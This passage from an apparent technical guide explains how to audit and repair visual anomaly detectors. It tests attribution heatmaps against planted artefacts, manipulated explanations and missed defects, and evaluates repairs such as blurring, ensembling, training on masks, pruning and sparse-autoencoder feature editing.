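1. Confirm that there is something to explain. The input should score well above normal ones, and the heatmap should line up with the picture. One standard method in the AI-image study returned a blank map for every picture because of a software problem. In another case, placing a heatmap on the full photograph instead of the cropped part that the detector saw lowered its match with the masks from 0.489 to 0.398.
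2. Randomise the weights and recompute the heatmap. Drop any method whose heatmap barely changes, unless its values add up exactly to the score by construction, in which case look at the detector.
3. Paste possible fillings into sound products, and keep two that hardly raise the score.
4. Run the deletion test on as many clear alarms as possible, against random, central and edge regions of the same size. With 19 random regions this takes 23 queries per photograph, including the original, or about a quarter of a second if each query takes 10 milliseconds.
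5. Repeat the test with the second filling. If the conclusion changes, the test hasn't settled whether the heatmap is right.
6. Replace the real defect, if someone can point to it. When the highlighted region beats the controls and replacing the defect does little, repair the detector. When the defect lowers the score and the highlighted region doesn't, try another explanation method. If neither lowers it, replace larger areas or several regions at once, because the score may come from many places.

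## What these audits miss and where they raise false alarms

An auditor who suspects that a detector relies on a watermark can look for it in the heatmaps and then test the suspicion with an intervention. But often nobody knows what is wrong with a detector, or whether anything is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) by planting faults in image classifiers and checking whether explanations revealed them.

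### Planted artefacts

The researchers used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They planted an artefact (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in the training pictures of one class. To confirm that a model relied on the artefact, they added it to pictures that the model had placed in other classes. If more than 85% of the predictions switched to the class with the artefact, they called the model reliant. They called a model clean if fewer than 10% switched, whichever artefact they added.

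They tried three kinds of explanation. Four attribution methods produced heatmaps. A concept method measured how strongly a class depended on a concept, such as the tag or the wrist, that the user had defined with example pictures. A ranking method listed the training pictures that most influenced the result for a test picture.

All three methods could expose the tag when the researchers knew about it and chose pictures that contained it. Heatmaps and concept scores did poorly at exposing the blur, even under these conditions. When the researchers acted as if they didn't know about the artefact and used only ordinary pictures, no method gave a conclusive warning. For example, the scores for anatomical concepts did not differ significantly between models that relied on the artefact and clean models.

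The heatmaps also raised false alarms. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look (1 means identical). These are the averages for pictures that contained the tag:

| Method | Hands, reliant model | Hands, clean model | Dogs, reliant model | Dogs, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
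| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the plain gradient heatmaps matched the tag slightly better for the clean model than for the one that relied on it. An auditor who saw a bright tag in such a heatmap could not tell whether the model relied on the tag.

Some of this relevance may be genuine, because a tag can shift a model's output slightly without changing its prediction. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a similar case. The researchers planted coughs in the training recordings of an emotion recognition model, and the explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. In the example shown, the explanation for a model trained on the original recordings centred on the word "great" but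 also gave the cough some weight. The researchers consider this reasonable, since that model's training data probably contained very few coughs. It would be a mistake to conclude from a faint highlight that the model depends on the cough.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier. Among people who got no hint about artefacts, the median rating of the model that relied on them was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds. The explanations made people more hesitant but didn't lead them to reject the model. The median fell below 3 only among people who knew about the possible artefacts and saw concept scores.

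### Information that people overlook

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that the measurements in that study are hard to interpret. They invented two explanation methods, one that produced heatmaps of pure noise and one that explained both the reliant and clean models perfectly. The structural similarity between the two models' heatmaps was 0.996 for the noise method and 0.991 for the perfect one. Adebayo and colleagues had reported values near zero for two random-noise images, so the measure evidently depends on how researchers prepare the maps. The 0.76 for the clean dog model therefore means little by itself. Comparing it with the 0.71 for the reliant model is safer, because both come from the same procedure.

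Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human judge with a neural network. For each artefact, they trained 100 reliant and 100 clean models to classify pictures of simple shapes. The judge learned from the heatmaps of 70 models of each kind, then used heatmaps to classify the other 60 models as reliant or clean. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Artefact | Flat shapes, all pictures | Flat shapes, unaffected pictures | Solid shapes, all pictures | Solid shapes, unaffected pictures |
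|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square in a corner | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise on every pixel | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The unaffected pictures contain no artefact and belong to classes that never had one in training. The researchers could see no sign in the solid-shape heatmaps that a model relied on the artefact, yet the judge was almost always right.

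This shows that the heatmaps contain information about the fault, but an auditor may be unable to extract it. The judge learned from 140 models that the researchers had already sorted, all with the same artefact. Someone auditing a single detector, who doesn't know what might be wrong, has no such collection. The two studies are therefore compatible, because people can fail to find a fault in heatmaps that contain evidence of it.

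Later work has made hidden faults easier to find once somebody suspects them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares the audited model with two others: one trained on data balanced for a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex, and one trained to predict that attribute. The method divides the pictures into regions and ranks the regions by their typical relevance in each model. If the audited model's ranking is closer to the attribute predictor's than the balanced model's is, the audited model may be using the attribute. This works on chest X-rays and brain scans, where people can't see the cue, but it requires every picture to be labelled with the suspected attribute.

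Auditors can cluster explanations without first naming a suspected shortcut. Pahde and colleagues found even an artificial change of brightness in chest X-rays this way, although one of their other methods did not show it clearly. However, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that clustering with SpRAy worked poorly on complex features and on data in which very few pictures broke the misleading pattern. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) points out that explanations may not reveal a shortcut in every picture, even when the model uses it consistently. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes finding spurious correlations as a significant challenge for current methods.

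### Which results apply to anomaly detectors

All of these experiments used classifiers, but the failure on unknown artefacts should carry over to anomaly detectors. As with the glare on the metal lids, an attribution can't show a response to something that is absent from the pictures it explains. The problem may be worse for a detector trained only on normal examples. A classifier's artefact is somewhere in its training data, where an auditor might find it. If a new lamp causes false alarms in a factory next year, its effect may not appear in any photograph the factory has now.

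The reverse case is easier because, if every normal photograph has a tag in one corner, a heatmap from a distance-based detector can highlight that corner when the tag is missing.

The blur result applies to pixel heatmaps, but not to attribution in general. Frequency heatmaps exposed the noise that D2Neighbors relied on, but the researchers first had to think to look at frequencies.

The false alarms found in classifiers don't apply directly to anomaly detectors. In a clean classifier, a highlighted tag is misleading because the tag hardly affects the prediction. In an anomaly detector trained on pictures without tags, a tag will often raise the score, and a heatmap that highlights it is then correct. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) adds a bright pixel to one class of test images after training, so that the classifier can't have learned to use it. Auditors can't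 simply reuse this test design, because an anomaly detector responds to novelty and so may well respond to the pixel.

A fair test would put tags on a random half of the normal training pictures, confirm that adding a tag no longer raises the score, and then check whether the heatmaps still highlight the tag. The classifier results apply more directly to detectors such as FCDD, which train on stand-ins for anomalies. FCDD learned to respond to watermarks much as the planted classifiers learned to respond to tags.

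### Defects that raise no alarm

Audits usually start with alarms, but missing a defective part may be the more serious mistake. The heatmap for a missed part may be almost blank, as with anomalies that leave no residual. If software scales the colours to each heatmap's own maximum, even this faint map will have a bright red spot, which the auditor could mistake for evidence.

To study missed defects, the auditor first has to find some, either through customer complaints or by inspecting parts that passed. If 1 in 1,000 passed parts is defective, a random sample of 300 contains no defective parts 74% of the time. The auditor would need to inspect about 3,000 parts for a 95% chance of finding at least one defective part. Making defects on purpose is quicker, but it only tests the kinds of defect that somebody thought of.

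For each missed defect, the auditor then asks why the score wasn't higher. The best comparison is the same part without the defect, or a close match. Suppose the alarm threshold is 20 and the sound version of a metal lid scores 12. The scratched version might score:

- 14, if the detector responds to the scratch, but too weakly;
- 12, if the detector doesn't respond to it at all;
- 9, if the scratch brings the lid closer to the detector's idea of normal, as blur did with the digits that KDE scored.

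If the scratched lid scores 14 and the sound lid used as the reference input scores 12, integrated gradients divides up only the 2-point difference. It might assign 9 points to the scratch and −7 to a reflection that the scratch interrupts. The detector would then be responding strongly to the scratch, but the change in the reflection would cancel most of that response.

The auditor can also increase the scratch's contrast until the alarm goes off. If the detector adds up squared pixel differences, doubling the contrast of a scratch that contributes 2 points raises its contribution to about 8 and the total score to 20, which is enough to set off the alarm. A scratch of this shape therefore needs about twice the contrast of the missed one to be detected.

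When the score doesn't change, the auditor should look for the stage where the scratch disappears. Resizing may remove it, which is one way smoother resizing could have caused PatchCore to miss more defects. The scratch may remain in the pixels but have no effect on the network's later features. Or the features may change, but towards another stored example.

In that last case, the auditor should look at the closest stored example for KDE, which the softmin weights identify, or the nearest stored patch for PatchCore. If it has a scratch too, a defective lid has slipped into the normal data. A heatmap of the missed lid would be nearly blank, so it wouldn't reveal this.

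### Missing parts and wrong counts

Sometimes a defect leaves no unusual pixel to highlight. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bag of screws with too few nuts. Every nut in the bag looks normal, and PatchCore compares patches without regard to their position, so each patch can closely match one from a normal image and the bag can get a low anomaly score. A detector that compares whole pictures could highlight the gap if the parts always lay in the same place, but in a loose bag the missing nut has no particular place.

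The MVTec LOCO dataset includes both local damage and logical anomalies, which are errors of count, composition or arrangement. On this dataset, PatchCore had an AUC of 0.877 for local damage and 0.797 for logical anomalies.

Their own detector combines four measures of appearance with a count. A segmentation model called SAM 3 looks for objects by name, such as "screw", "nut" and "washer", and the detector counts the results at several confidence levels. The count score is

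$$s = \sum_j w_j\,\frac{|c_j-\mu_j|}{\sigma_j}, \qquad w_j=\frac{1}{1+(v_j/0.25)^2}, \qquad v_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j+0.3}$$

where $c_j$ is a count in the new picture, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the average and standard deviation of that count in normal pictures. The detector never lets $\sigma_j$ fall below 0.3, so that a count that never varies doesn't cause a division by zero. The weight $w_j$ reduces the influence of unreliable counts.

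This makes it possible to explain an alarm as "0 vs. 2", meaning the detector counted none of a part that normally appears twice. An inspector can check this immediately, which is an advantage over a heatmap.

The explanation depends on accurate counting. Suppose a normal bag has two washers and the program always counts them correctly. A missing washer then adds 2.6 to the score at each confidence level. If the count instead varies with a standard deviation of 1, the same missing washer adds only 0.25. Li and colleagues show two normal bags that contain identical parts but for which the program counted different numbers of nuts. On screw bags, the detector's AUC for logical anomalies was 0.772, its lowest for any product. The user also has to name the parts, so an unlisted part can go missing without affecting the count.

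A correct count may also not be the reason for the alarm. When the researchers removed the counting, the AUC for logical anomalies fell only from 0.890 to 0.856, so the appearance measures can detect many of these anomalies on their own. An auditor can test this by resetting the counts to their normal averages. The detector scales each of its five measures so that 99% of normal pictures score below 1, raises them to the sixth power, adds them up and takes the sixth root. In this invented example, the three measures not shown are all 0.9:

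| Source of the alarm | Appearance measure | Count measure | Final score | Final score with normal counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.82 | 1.81 |
| Count | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.82 | 1.13 |

If the appearance measure is one of the two measures that the detector uses as evidence of a logical anomaly, the paper's procedure would report the most unusual count in both cases, even though the count explains the alarm only in the lower row.

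In Li and colleagues' test, the detector's choice between "logical" and "structural" matched the true type for 73.8% of anomalies. They call its explanations largely faithful on this basis, but a correct choice doesn't show how the detector reached its score. If the detector flagged a missing pin because of an odd texture, the accurate explanation would be "structural", which this test would count as an error. For pushpins, the choice was correct for 52.9% of anomalies, about what guessing would achieve if the two types were equally common.

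### What counts as a right reason

A real defect can have visible effects outside its defect mask. A cracked bottle leaks, so a low liquid level is real evidence of the crack. If a detector responds only to the level, none of the relevance falls inside a mask drawn around the crack, and an audit based on the mask would wrongly flag this as a Clever Hans effect.

Adebayo and colleagues define a spurious signal as one that predicts the answer but has no meaningful connection to the process that generated the data. They add that identifying such signals requires "domain expertise". The liquid level is a legitimate clue to a leak under this definition, but the glare on the scratched lids was spurious because it came from the technician's tilting rather than from the scratches.

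A real causal connection doesn't make a clue sufficient, though. A detector that relies on the liquid level will miss a crack that hasn't leaked yet. It will also flag an intact but underfilled bottle, which the factory may or may not want. Medical images contain harder cases. Pacemakers are more common in the chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, and Pahde and colleagues treat them as an artefact. A pacemaker suggests heart disease, but it doesn't show how large the heart is. They also note that a heatmap can't separate an artefact from relevant tissue when the artefact lies on top of it.

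As with the glare, more test data may not settle such questions. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) considers a model that predicts a disease from how patients are positioned for an X-ray. If position and disease go together in every available group of patients, its test results can be identical to those of a model that detects the disease. Researchers would have to intervene or find a setting where the two don't go together, such as a ward that positions every patient the same way. Either way, they need to know something about the disease beforehand. A factory can easily create such a setting by photographing undamaged and scratched lids on the same fixed stand.

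An engineer could draw two masks, one for the defect and one for its known consequences, before seeing any heatmaps. The engineer could then report, for example, that 20% of the relevance falls on the crack, 70% on the liquid level and 10% elsewhere. The order matters because people can usually think of a reason the highlighted region might be relevant once they have seen a heatmap.

### Manipulated explanations

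Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that someone can also change a heatmap deliberately by editing the input. In one example, a barely visible change to a photograph of a dog made its heatmap resemble that of a cat photograph. They adjusted the pixels in thousands of small steps to bring the heatmap closer to the target while keeping the network's output almost constant. This worked for six attribution methods, including integrated gradients and LRP, with 100 photographs for each, and the predicted class never changed.

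The paper traces this to the shape of the network's function. The gradient at an input is perpendicular to the surface of inputs that produce the same output. In a ReLU network this surface has sharp bends, so a small step along it can change the gradient's direction sharply. Replacing the ReLU units with a smoother function when computing the heatmap largely recovered the original explanations and made new attacks harder.

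A supplier could also manipulate the model. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, give the example of a bank whose model weights an applicant's gender at 0.9 and income at 0.1. The bank adds a third feature, taxes, which are always 40% of income, and then adds $1000\,(0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes})$ to the model. This term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient for gender, income and taxes changes from $(0.9,\,0.1,\,0)$ to $(0.9,\,400.1,\,-1000)$, which makes gender look unimportant.

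Realistic changes to the inputs show that the manipulated model's explanation is false. In both models, switching gender (coded as −1 or 1) changes the sum that determines the decision by 1.8, while raising income by 1 and taxes by 0.4 changes it by only 0.1. Raising income by 1 without raising taxes changes the sum by 0.1 in the original model and 400.1 in the manipulated one, but no real applicant would have that combination of values. A deletion test that replaces features with unrealistic values could therefore support the false explanation.

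Anders and colleagues prove that such a manipulated version exists for any classifier with bounded slopes, if the data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input. The two versions agree on that surface but can differ away from it, where many anomalies lie. A supplier who altered an anomaly detector this way could preserve its scores for normal products, and perhaps for the known test defects, but would risk changing its scores for new defects. Testing the detector on new defects is therefore a good way to check for manipulation.

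Their proposed defence transfers less well to anomaly detectors. It keeps only the part of an explanation that runs along the surface where the data lie, which removes the bank's extra term. But an applicant whose taxes don't match their income is anomalous because they are off that surface, so the defence could also remove the part that explains the alarm.

Liznerski and colleagues suggested that FCDD should resist manipulation better because its heatmap is tied directly to the score, but they left this for future work. The design prevents some manipulation. The heatmap's entries can't be negative and must add up to the score, so nobody can pair a high score with a blank heatmap or a near-zero score with large entries. But the score doesn't determine where the large entries are. A score of 30 could come from entries over a scratch or over a harmless corner, especially if each entry's receptive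 field covers the whole picture.

*PatchGuard* (2025) describes the robustness of anomaly localisation as underexplored and considers attacks that raise the values in a normal picture's heatmap or lower those in an anomalous picture's heatmap. Such an attack on FCDD would change the score along with the heatmap. The heatmap would still explain the score correctly, but the score would be wrong.

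## Repairing the detector and auditing it again

The researchers who saw KDE respond to wood grain suggest repairing the data first. An engineer would add stained planks without stripes, or sound planks with strong stripes, so that stripes and defects are no longer correlated. If no more planks are available, blurred or sharpened copies of the existing photographs may help. If the detector still responds to the stripes, the engineer has to change the model or combine it with others, depending on what the audit found.

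### Blurring the input

If frequency heatmaps show that fine noise adds to the score, blurring the image before the detector scores it can remove the noise. Kauffmann and colleagues (2024) added a blur to the input of D2Neighbors and PatchCore. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the 11 by 11 pixels around it. They added it before training, so it smooths the stored normal examples as well as the new photographs.

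In the earlier plank example, the stored plank and the input each added 40 points of noise, and the defect added 20. Suppose the blur cuts each 40 points of noise to about 1 and leaves a wide defect almost unchanged. With rough resizing, the sound plank now scores 2 and the defective one 22. With smooth resizing, they score 1 and 21, so a threshold of 10 separates them in both cases.

The measured F1 scores follow the same pattern:

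| Detector | Original resizing | Smoother resizing |
|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors with blur | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| PatchCore with blur | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The blur may also remove hairline defects. For a detector that adds up squared differences, we can calculate how much of each kind of difference remains after the blur. The table assumes a blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, a common default for this size.

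| Difference from a normal photograph | Share of its squared contrast that survives |
|---|---|
| Wide stain or change of lighting | nearly 100% |
| Line one pixel wide | 14% |
| Speck of one pixel | 2% |
| Independent noise in every pixel | 2% |

The blur therefore makes a hairline seven times stronger relative to the noise, but seven times weaker relative to a change of lighting, so it helps only if noise was hiding the line. A one-pixel speck becomes no stronger relative to the noise and much weaker relative to the lighting.

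The blur improved PatchCore's results on toothbrushes, whose defects include thin bent bristles. With the new resizing method, its F1 was 0.64 without the blur and 0.98 with it. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that PatchCore's pretrained network processes blurred pictures better. But on wood with the original resizing, the blur lowered PatchCore's F1 from 0.98 to 0.95, or about four more mistakes among 79 planks. Many cracks are also thinner than a bristle, so the improvement on toothbrushes may not carry over to them. A vertical crack one pixel wide in a photograph 1,000 pixels across has a 22% chance of surviving nearest-neighbour resizing to 224 pixels, and if it is lost, no later step can restore it. Before accepting a blur, an auditor should draw lines of various widths and contrasts on photographs of defect-free products and compare the faintest line that each version of the detector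 catches.

The researchers who found that KDE responded to the grain in photographs of wood changed its distance measure to fix this. The new measure effectively blurs each photograph only horizontally, which averages out the grain's vertical stripes. The cosine similarity between heatmaps and defect masks rose from 0.34 to 0.38, while the AUC fell from 94.7% to 87%. They consider the lower AUC more realistic because the stripes happened to correlate with defects in the test set.

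That is plausible, but a horizontal blur also weakens any crack that runs along the grain, which would also lower the AUC. Only test planks on which stripes and defects vary independently could separate the two explanations. Either way, the heatmaps improved only slightly. A cosine similarity of 0.38 is equivalent to highlighting an area evenly when the defect makes up only 14% of it.

### Combining detectors

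When several detectors fail in different ways, the average of their scores may be based on a wider range of evidence. Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) combined KDE, an autoencoder and a deep one-class model. They rescaled each model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1 over the training photographs, then averaged the three.

They describe this as a soft version of "or", where a strong response from any one detector is enough, but averaging dilutes a lone response. If one detector gives a part a score of 6 and the other two give it 0, the average is 2, the same as for a part that all three score at 2. With a threshold of 3, the combination misses the first part even though one detector scored it as extremely unusual.

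On MVTec AD, the combined detector's heatmaps covered more kinds of features and overlapped with the defects more often than those of single detectors, though still far from matching the masks. Its average AUC was below the deep model's, which is unsurprising because all three models have equal weight and the deep model's AUC averages 88 over the 15 categories, compared with about 63 for each of the other two.

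The paper nonetheless ranks the combined detector first, on the grounds that it had a lower Clever Hans score than the deep model. But part of that improvement may simply reflect the lower AUC. The ranking also depends on how much weight each number gets, which the paper doesn't specify. If $E$ is the explanation accuracy and the Clever Hans score counts with weight $w$, the overall result is

$$\text{AUC} - w\,(\text{AUC}-E) = (1-w)\,\text{AUC} + w\,E$$

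The deep model ranks first at $w=0$, while at $w=1$ the AUC drops out and the ranking depends only on the heatmaps. The paper plots the averages without printing them, so it's hard to tell where the order changes. The results support the narrower claim that the combination detected anomalies somewhat less well on this test set but used evidence from more sources. Kauffmann and colleagues expect the wider evidence to help with new defects, but an auditor would have to test this on defect types missing from the original test set. A combination can also inherit false alarms, because KDE's response to wood grain still counts for a third of the score.

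### Training on defect masks

FCDD allows a more direct repair if its heatmaps miss the defects and the factory has a few annotated examples. Liznerski and colleagues added one real defective photograph of each defect type to the training data, along with its mask. This came to between 3 and 8 photographs per category. For a photograph with $m$ pixels, FCDD now applies its penalty for normal pictures outside the mask and its penalty for anomalous pictures inside it:

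$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}(1-Y_j)\,A'_j \;-\; \log\!\left(1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} Y_j\,A'_j\right)\right)$$

where $A'_j$ is the enlarged heatmap's value at pixel $j$, and $Y_j$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. Because both parts divide by the total number of pixels, a small defect needs a very strong response. If a defect covers 100 of 10,000 pixels and the heatmap averages 10 there, the second part is still 2.35. Reducing it to 0.05 takes an average of 300.

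The mean pixel AUC rose from 0.92 to 0.96. Pills improved most, from 0.81 to 0.97, while bottles fell from 0.97 to 0.96. FCDD's anomaly score is the sum of the values in its coarse heatmap, so training the heatmap also changes what drives the score. Training another detector to produce better-looking explanations wouldn't guarantee a change in what drives its score.

The main risk is that the detector learns only the defects in the masks. The test photographs showed the same types of defect as the training photographs, so the 0.96 is little evidence of how the detector handles a type that nobody has annotated. Agreement with masks is also weaker evidence once the detector has trained on masks. To test for this risk, an auditor can leave one defect type out of training, measure the heatmaps on that type, and repeat for each other type.

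### Pruning features

If the audit finds that a pretrained network responds to something irrelevant, an engineer can switch off the features responsible. Kauffmann and colleagues (2024) did this with CLIP, whose response to a printed logo had misled a truck classifier. They removed the feature maps in an early layer that responded most to text. With five removed, accuracy on trucks with an added logo rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original photographs was 85.2%. Removing twenty was too many, and both accuracies fell to 81.2%.

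This requires knowing the fault. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, address classifiers with faults that nobody has found. A user receives a trained network and has only clean photographs. The heatmaps look right because no photograph contains the watermark or whatever else would trigger the fault. The method therefore weakens every feature that the clean photographs rarely activate. It multiplies feature $i$, with value $a_i$, by

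$$c_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]+\lambda}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]$ is the average of the squared value over the clean photographs and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pruning. With $\lambda=1$, a feature with an average square of 9 keeps 90% of its value, and one with an average square of 0.01 keeps 1%. A better version first finds the main directions in which the features vary together, using principal component analysis (PCA), and prunes those directions instead of individual features.

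On handwritten digits with an artificial mark in the corner, the original network lost about 30% of its accuracy when every test digit had the mark, while the pruned networks lost almost none. On photographs of skin lesions, the PCA version was the only method that gained more than 10 percentage points on pictures with misleading coloured patches. Retraining on the clean photographs gained almost nothing there, so leaving a feature out of the new data didn't make the network stop using it. On photographs of mountain bikes, no method improved on the original network. Pruning can also reduce accuracy on clean photographs, and Linhardt and colleagues suggest accepting a loss of 1% to 5%. BIFOLD's *Publication Highlight* on the work mentions plans to make the pruning more precise, so that it spares useful neurons.

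Applying this method to anomaly detection is risky because a feature that barely responds to normal photographs may be the one that responds to a defect. *SubspaceAD* (2026) depends on such features. It finds the main directions of variation in normal patches and scores a new patch by the part that lies outside them. Suppose normal patches vary with an average square of 9 along one direction and 0.01 along another. A defect that moves a patch by 4 along the second direction adds 16 to its squared distance. After pruning with $\lambda=1$, the same defect adds 0.0016.

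Two other studies support this concern. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) found that the directions in which normal data varies little were the crucial ones for separating anomalies. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that such directions contributed little to classification but seemed useful for detecting unusual inputs. A detector may therefore need directions that a classifier can often do without. The formula weakens the features for both an unseen watermark and an unseen scratch, because neither feature is activated in clean photographs. An engineer should therefore prune an anomaly detector's features only if someone has identified them as irrelevant.

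### Editing PatchCore feature by feature

In *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026) identify such features automatically. Their method suits a detector that responds to both real defects and harmless variation such as glare, and it leaves the trained detector unchanged.

If $z_p$ is the list of features for patch $p$ and $m_p$ is its nearest match in PatchCore's memory, the residual is $r_p = z_p - m_p$, and its length is the patch's distance. The length doesn't reveal what is unusual about the patch, but the direction might. The method has four steps:

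1. Compute the residuals for a small calibration set, half of it normal photographs and half anomalous ones.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on the residuals. This network learns 64 directions $w_j$, here called sparse features, and approximates each residual as a sum of at most four of them, in amounts $h_j$.
3. Ask a multimodal model, a language model that also accepts images, to describe each sparse feature and label it as "anomaly", "distractor" or "uncertain".
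4. Remove the distractors, multiply the anomaly features by a factor $\alpha$, and let PatchCore score the edited patch.

For the third step, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to label 64 sparse features. For each feature, the model received the calibration patches that activated the feature most strongly, similar-looking patches that didn't activate it at all, and nine photographs of normal products. Labelling all 64 features cost about $3. On average, the model labelled 22 as anomalies and 41 as distractors.

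The edited patch is

$$\tilde z_p = m_p + \sum_j s_j\,h_j\,w_j + \varepsilon_p$$

where $s_j$ is 0 for a distractor, $\alpha$ for an anomaly feature and 1 for an uncertain one. The last term, $\varepsilon_p$, is the part of the residual that the sparse autoencoder fails to reproduce. The method keeps it because a new kind of defect may not resemble anything in the calibration set. PatchCore then looks for the nearest stored patch again, since the edit may have changed which one that is.

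In an example with invented numbers, one sparse feature represents glare and another, at right angles to it, represents scratches. The leftover part is zero, and $\alpha$ is 2.

| Metal lid | Glare | Scratch | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, with glare | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Scratched, no glare | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Before the edit, the undamaged lid has the higher score. In a real example from the study, removing a feature the model described as glossy glare lowered a normal can's score by 29%.

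#### Does it matter which features are edited?

Any edit might change the AUC, so De Santis and colleagues included several controls. One edited the same number of sparse features, chosen at random. Another calculated each feature's AUC on the calibration photographs, then amplified features with an AUC above 0.5 and removed those below, without using a model to interpret them. A third added the normal calibration photographs to PatchCore's memory.

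They tested 40 product categories from four collections, using both the original photographs and digital copies with changed brightness or contrast, or added blur or noise. They also tested three categories from RobustAD, which includes photographs taken under different lighting, against different backgrounds or with the object in a different position. The table gives the average AUC.

| Version of PatchCore | 40 categories, original | 40 categories, altered by software | RobustAD, original | RobustAD, real changes |
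|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.872 | 0.807 | 0.875 | 0.607 |
| More normal photographs | 0.875 | 0.808 | 0.883 | 0.613 |
| Random features edited | 0.854 | 0.789 | 0.891 | 0.606 |
| Features chosen by calibration AUC | 0.881 | 0.819 | 0.891 | 0.564 |
| Features chosen by the model's labels | 0.886 | 0.821 | 0.906 | 0.660 |

Random edits made PatchCore worse on the 40 categories, so the choice of features matters. The labels account for only part of the improvement, since choosing features by calibration AUC instead achieved about two thirds of it on the original photographs and nearly all of it on the altered ones.

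The two methods gave different results under real changes, where choosing features by calibration AUC made PatchCore worse. A likely reason is a coincidence like the glare on the scratched lids. If the scratched lids in a small calibration set also have more glare, the glare feature gets an AUC above 0.5 and the rule amplifies it. A model that recognises glare can still label it a distractor.

This evidence comes from only three categories, and circuit boards account for about four fifths of the total gain. Their AUC under real changes rose from 0.394 to 0.521, so the repair took the detector from worse than guessing to about as good as guessing. The other two categories gained less than two points each. A simple classifier trained on the same network's features, with the calibration photographs included, averaged 0.648 under real changes, not far below 0.660, but it scored only 0.787 on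 the 40 categories.

The benefit also depended on the network that supplies PatchCore's features. In a test on five categories, the edits raised AUC by 2.9 points with the main network, DINOv3, but lowered it by 0.2 with WideResNet-50-2, an older network often used with PatchCore. On the original photographs, unedited PatchCore with the older network scored 0.921, almost as high as the edited version with DINOv3 (0.926). Trying another network may therefore be a simpler first step. On FRE, a detector that scores by reconstruction error, the edits added 2.0 points on the original photographs but made almost no difference on altered ones.

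#### What the labels leave out

To test the labels, the researchers edited sparse features one at a time. Removing an "anomaly" feature lowered the scores of anomalous photographs more than those of normal ones, and the difference was statistically significant across the 43 categories. Removing a "distractor" feature had similar effects on both groups. These results support the labels on average, but any single label may be wrong, and removing a feature for glare could also hide a scratch that looks like a glossy highlight. Two other models agreed with 81% and 70% of GPT-5.6 Sol's labels, but edits based on their labels also improved the average AUC.

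The sparse features also describe only part of each residual. On test photographs, the cosine similarity between a residual and its reconstruction was about 0.5, so the features account for roughly a quarter of the residual's squared length. When the researchers scored photographs using only the leftover part, the AUC was 0.870, almost the same as the unedited detector's 0.872. A response to a watermark could remain in that part, where no label describes it, so an audit still has to trace the edited detector's score rather than rely on the list of labels.

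The method needs some anomalous photographs, which many factories don't have. The calibration sets for the 40 categories contained a median of 20 photographs, half of them anomalous, and those for RobustAD contained a median of 150. The anomalous photographs help determine the sparse features and provide examples for the labels. The researchers also used them to choose $\alpha$, but this mattered less. A fixed $\alpha$ of 2 gave an AUC of 0.884 on the original photographs and was slightly better than the chosen values on the altered ones (0.825 against 0.821).

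### The second audit

A repaired detector should be audited again, because a higher score on the photographs that guided the repair is weak evidence that it works. A higher score on photographs altered with software is also weak evidence. Choosing features by calibration AUC gained 1.2 points on software-altered photographs but lost 4.3 points under real changes. The changed-conditions test should therefore use real photographs taken under conditions the factory expects, such as a replacement lamp or a different camera.

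1. **Fix the test before starting the repair.** Write down the fault, the changed condition, the number of parts and the results that would count as success. For example, the AUC under the new lamp must be within 0.02 of the AUC under the old one, and the detector must catch every scratch above a stated width. Include one change that played no part in the diagnosis.
2. **Collect fresh parts.** New photographs of the old parts aren't enough, because the repair may have adapted to those parts. De Santis and colleagues kept all photographs of the same scene together for this reason when they divided one of their collections. Include the defects that the repair is most likely to hide: hairlines after a blur, an unannotated defect type after training on masks, and shiny defects after the removal of a glare feature.
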